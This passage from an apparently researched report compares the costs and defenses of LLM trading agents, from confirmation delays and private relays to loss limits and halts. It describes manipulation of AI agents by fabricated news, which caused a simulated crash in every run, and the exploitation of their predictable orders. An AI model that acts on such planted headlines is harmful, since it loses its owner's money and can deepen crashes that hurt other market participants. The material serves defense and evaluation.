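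Earnings reports also come in bunches, and a $20,000 account can hold only five of these positions at once. It would probably miss some reports in busy weeks and sit idle in others.

### How much capital covers the fixed costs

If both strategies scale up without moving prices, the fast one breaks even at $38,000 without confirmation and at about $48,000 with the second feed and the 20-minute wait. Confirmation saves more per dollar traded than it loses in edge, but the $100 fee outweighs that gain for accounts below about $78,000.

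The slow strategy, with its free defenses, needs only about $2,100. If its edge is half the estimate, it needs $7,500.

For the fast strategy, the choice of model matters more than any of the defenses. Its 2,100 calls a month would cost $1,028 with Claude Fable 5 instead of $42 with Qwen, and the strategy would then need about $285,000 to break even without confirmation.

More capital doesn't help if the edge doesn't cover the costs that grow with trading. The fast strategy's trading costs and losses to fakes total 8 basis points, so if its gross edge is 7 basis points instead of 10, it loses more money as the account grows.

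### Which defenses each strategy can bear

The fast strategy keeps 2 basis points per dollar traded before its running costs, while the defended slow strategy keeps almost 12. If either strategy traded blockchain tokens with the same margins, it could also use batch auctions and private relays.

| Defense | Fast strategy | Slow strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Varying order sizes and times slightly | Yes, if the delay is a few minutes at most | Yes, but small orders gain little |
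| Second paid news feed | Only with a larger account | Unnecessary when it can use filings |
| Waiting 20 minutes | Only if the edge fades slowly | Yes, before the market opens |
| Batch auction with a 2-basis-point fee | No, unless it saves at least as much elsewhere | Yes, if the tokens attract sandwich attacks |
| Private relay without a fee | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on withdrawals | Yes | Yes |
| Daily cap on purchases | Only if it leaves room for every trade | Yes, if it allows a full $4,000 position |

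Whether the fast strategy should wait for confirmation depends on how quickly its edge fades. Confirmation would save only 2.7 basis points in losses to fakes, so even if it were free, a 20-minute wait would be worthwhile only if the edge took more than about 44 minutes to halve. The study measured delays of 1 to 60 minutes and found no clear effect, but it had too few events to rule out a much faster decline.

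### Defenses that overlap or interfere

As with news sources, a second filter adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and it may block more genuine reports.

Some defenses cost less when combined. An agent that has already waited 20 minutes for confirmation loses almost nothing by waiting another 15 seconds for a batch auction. If the confirmation time varies between reports, the timing of the agent's orders also becomes less predictable. But the agent has to recalculate its price limit after the wait. Otherwise, if the report is genuine and has moved the market, no seller will accept the old limit.

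Other defenses overlap completely. An order on CoW Swap already stays out of the public mempool, so also sending it to a private relay adds no protection. Paying for both makes sense only if the agent uses them for different trades.

A daily cap can make an agent easier to predict. If it is buying $8,000 of a stock and is limited to $2,000 a day, an observer who has seen the first two purchases can guess the next two. Buying uneven amounts below the cap would hide the pattern but take longer.

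Smaller positions limit the loss from a fake, but they don't reduce the fixed costs. If the fast strategy halves its positions, its monthly loss to fakes falls from $120 to $60, but its overall loss grows from $72 to $112.

A stop-loss, an order to sell when the price falls by a set amount, can make an agent sell because of false news that its news filter rejected. Suppose the filter rejects a false report of bankruptcy, but other agents believe it and sell. The falling price triggers the stop-loss, and the agent sells too, perhaps just before the report is denied. Removing the stop-loss would expose the agent to real crashes. Holding a broader index fund or a smaller position would reduce both risks.

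### The argument that defenses are cheap

Wang and Saxena's review of trading agents urges owners to check sources, enforce loss limits outside the model, and have a way to halt trading that doesn't depend on the model. They tested the last two in a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decisions as the models they had studied. One fake headline caused a crash in every run. Even without an attacker, agents that sold as prices fell deepened a 9.2% crash to 17.3%. An automatic halt and hard loss limits removed both effects. Both defenses can be simple programs that need no extra model calls or news feeds.

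Barton and colleagues used actual market prices to calculate how the live fleets would have done if every position had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result would have improved by 39 basis points per position, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoiding forced closures. An owner would find it hard to get as much improvement from news.

Even with the best of the 16 exit rules tested, positions lost an average of 9.5 basis points. The rules reduced losing agents' losses, but those agents would have avoided the losses entirely by not trading. In one 48-hour period, a software quota also caused 24 of 35 new positions to open without their protective orders.

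### The argument that defenses remove the edge

A critic of these defenses could object that news is most profitable before anyone has had time to check it. Wang and Saxena support this objection in their fabricated-news benchmark, where the named sources and urgent wording that make a fake convincing are also common in real breaking news. They don't conclude that defenses make trading pointless, but that would follow if an agent's whole edge came from trading in the minutes before confirmation.

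The stock study's largest price moves followed earnings and forecasts released outside regular trading hours, as this argument would predict. After such news, the ten most heavily covered stocks moved 1.64% in the direction of the news by the next day's close, including 0.68 percentage points in the first hour. The same kind of news released during trading hours had no clear effect. At night, fewer people are available to confirm or deny a story, and orders move prices more.

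The argument is weak for earnings reports, however, because an agent that reads the company's own release gets the confirmation along with the news. It is much stronger for rumors, arrests and takeovers. Other news outside trading hours moved the ten stocks by only 0.15% in the first hour, measured from the last price before the headline. An agent that traded on it would capture less than that, so a defense might have very little edge to remove.

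### The argument that most agents have no edge to protect

Barton and colleagues found no directional edge in either of their fleets, for any group of agents or source of information they examined. The stock study reached the same conclusion and recommends that builders supply an edge, such as private data or a tested signal, and use the model to carry out the plan. Its agents followed rules well. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain markets cut the average share of its portfolio in stocks by 30 percentage points but didn't improve its choice of stocks.

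In one experiment, Barton and colleagues showed models the same situation three times and required a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The trades did equally well however often a model changed its choice. If an agent can replace one trade with another without doing worse, its orders contain no information worth hiding.

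Public tests may miss the agents that do have an edge. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* argues that publicized bots are crude compared with the methods of professional trading firms, which rarely publish what works. A firm with a profitable agent has little reason to enter it in a public contest. The stock study also tested only general-purpose agents using public information about large companies, and its results don't apply to small stocks, where prices react more slowly. These limits don't show that any particular agent has an edge, so its owner still needs evidence that it does.

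Even a real edge may not last. Interactive Brokers' *LLMs and the Shortening Shelf Life of Copyable Alpha* argues that language models help more people find and copy strategies based on public data, so the profit runs out sooner. If an edge lasts two years, the five-year test the slow strategy needs would end after the profit was gone.

An owner can start by testing with simulated money, which risks only the running costs. In the example, those would be about $1,060 for seven months of the fast strategy or $600 for five years of the slow one. An agent trading simulated money reads the same fake news as one trading real money, so the owner can also measure how often it falls for fakes. The owner can't measure how much opponents would take by trading against the agent's orders, because opponents can't see simulated orders.
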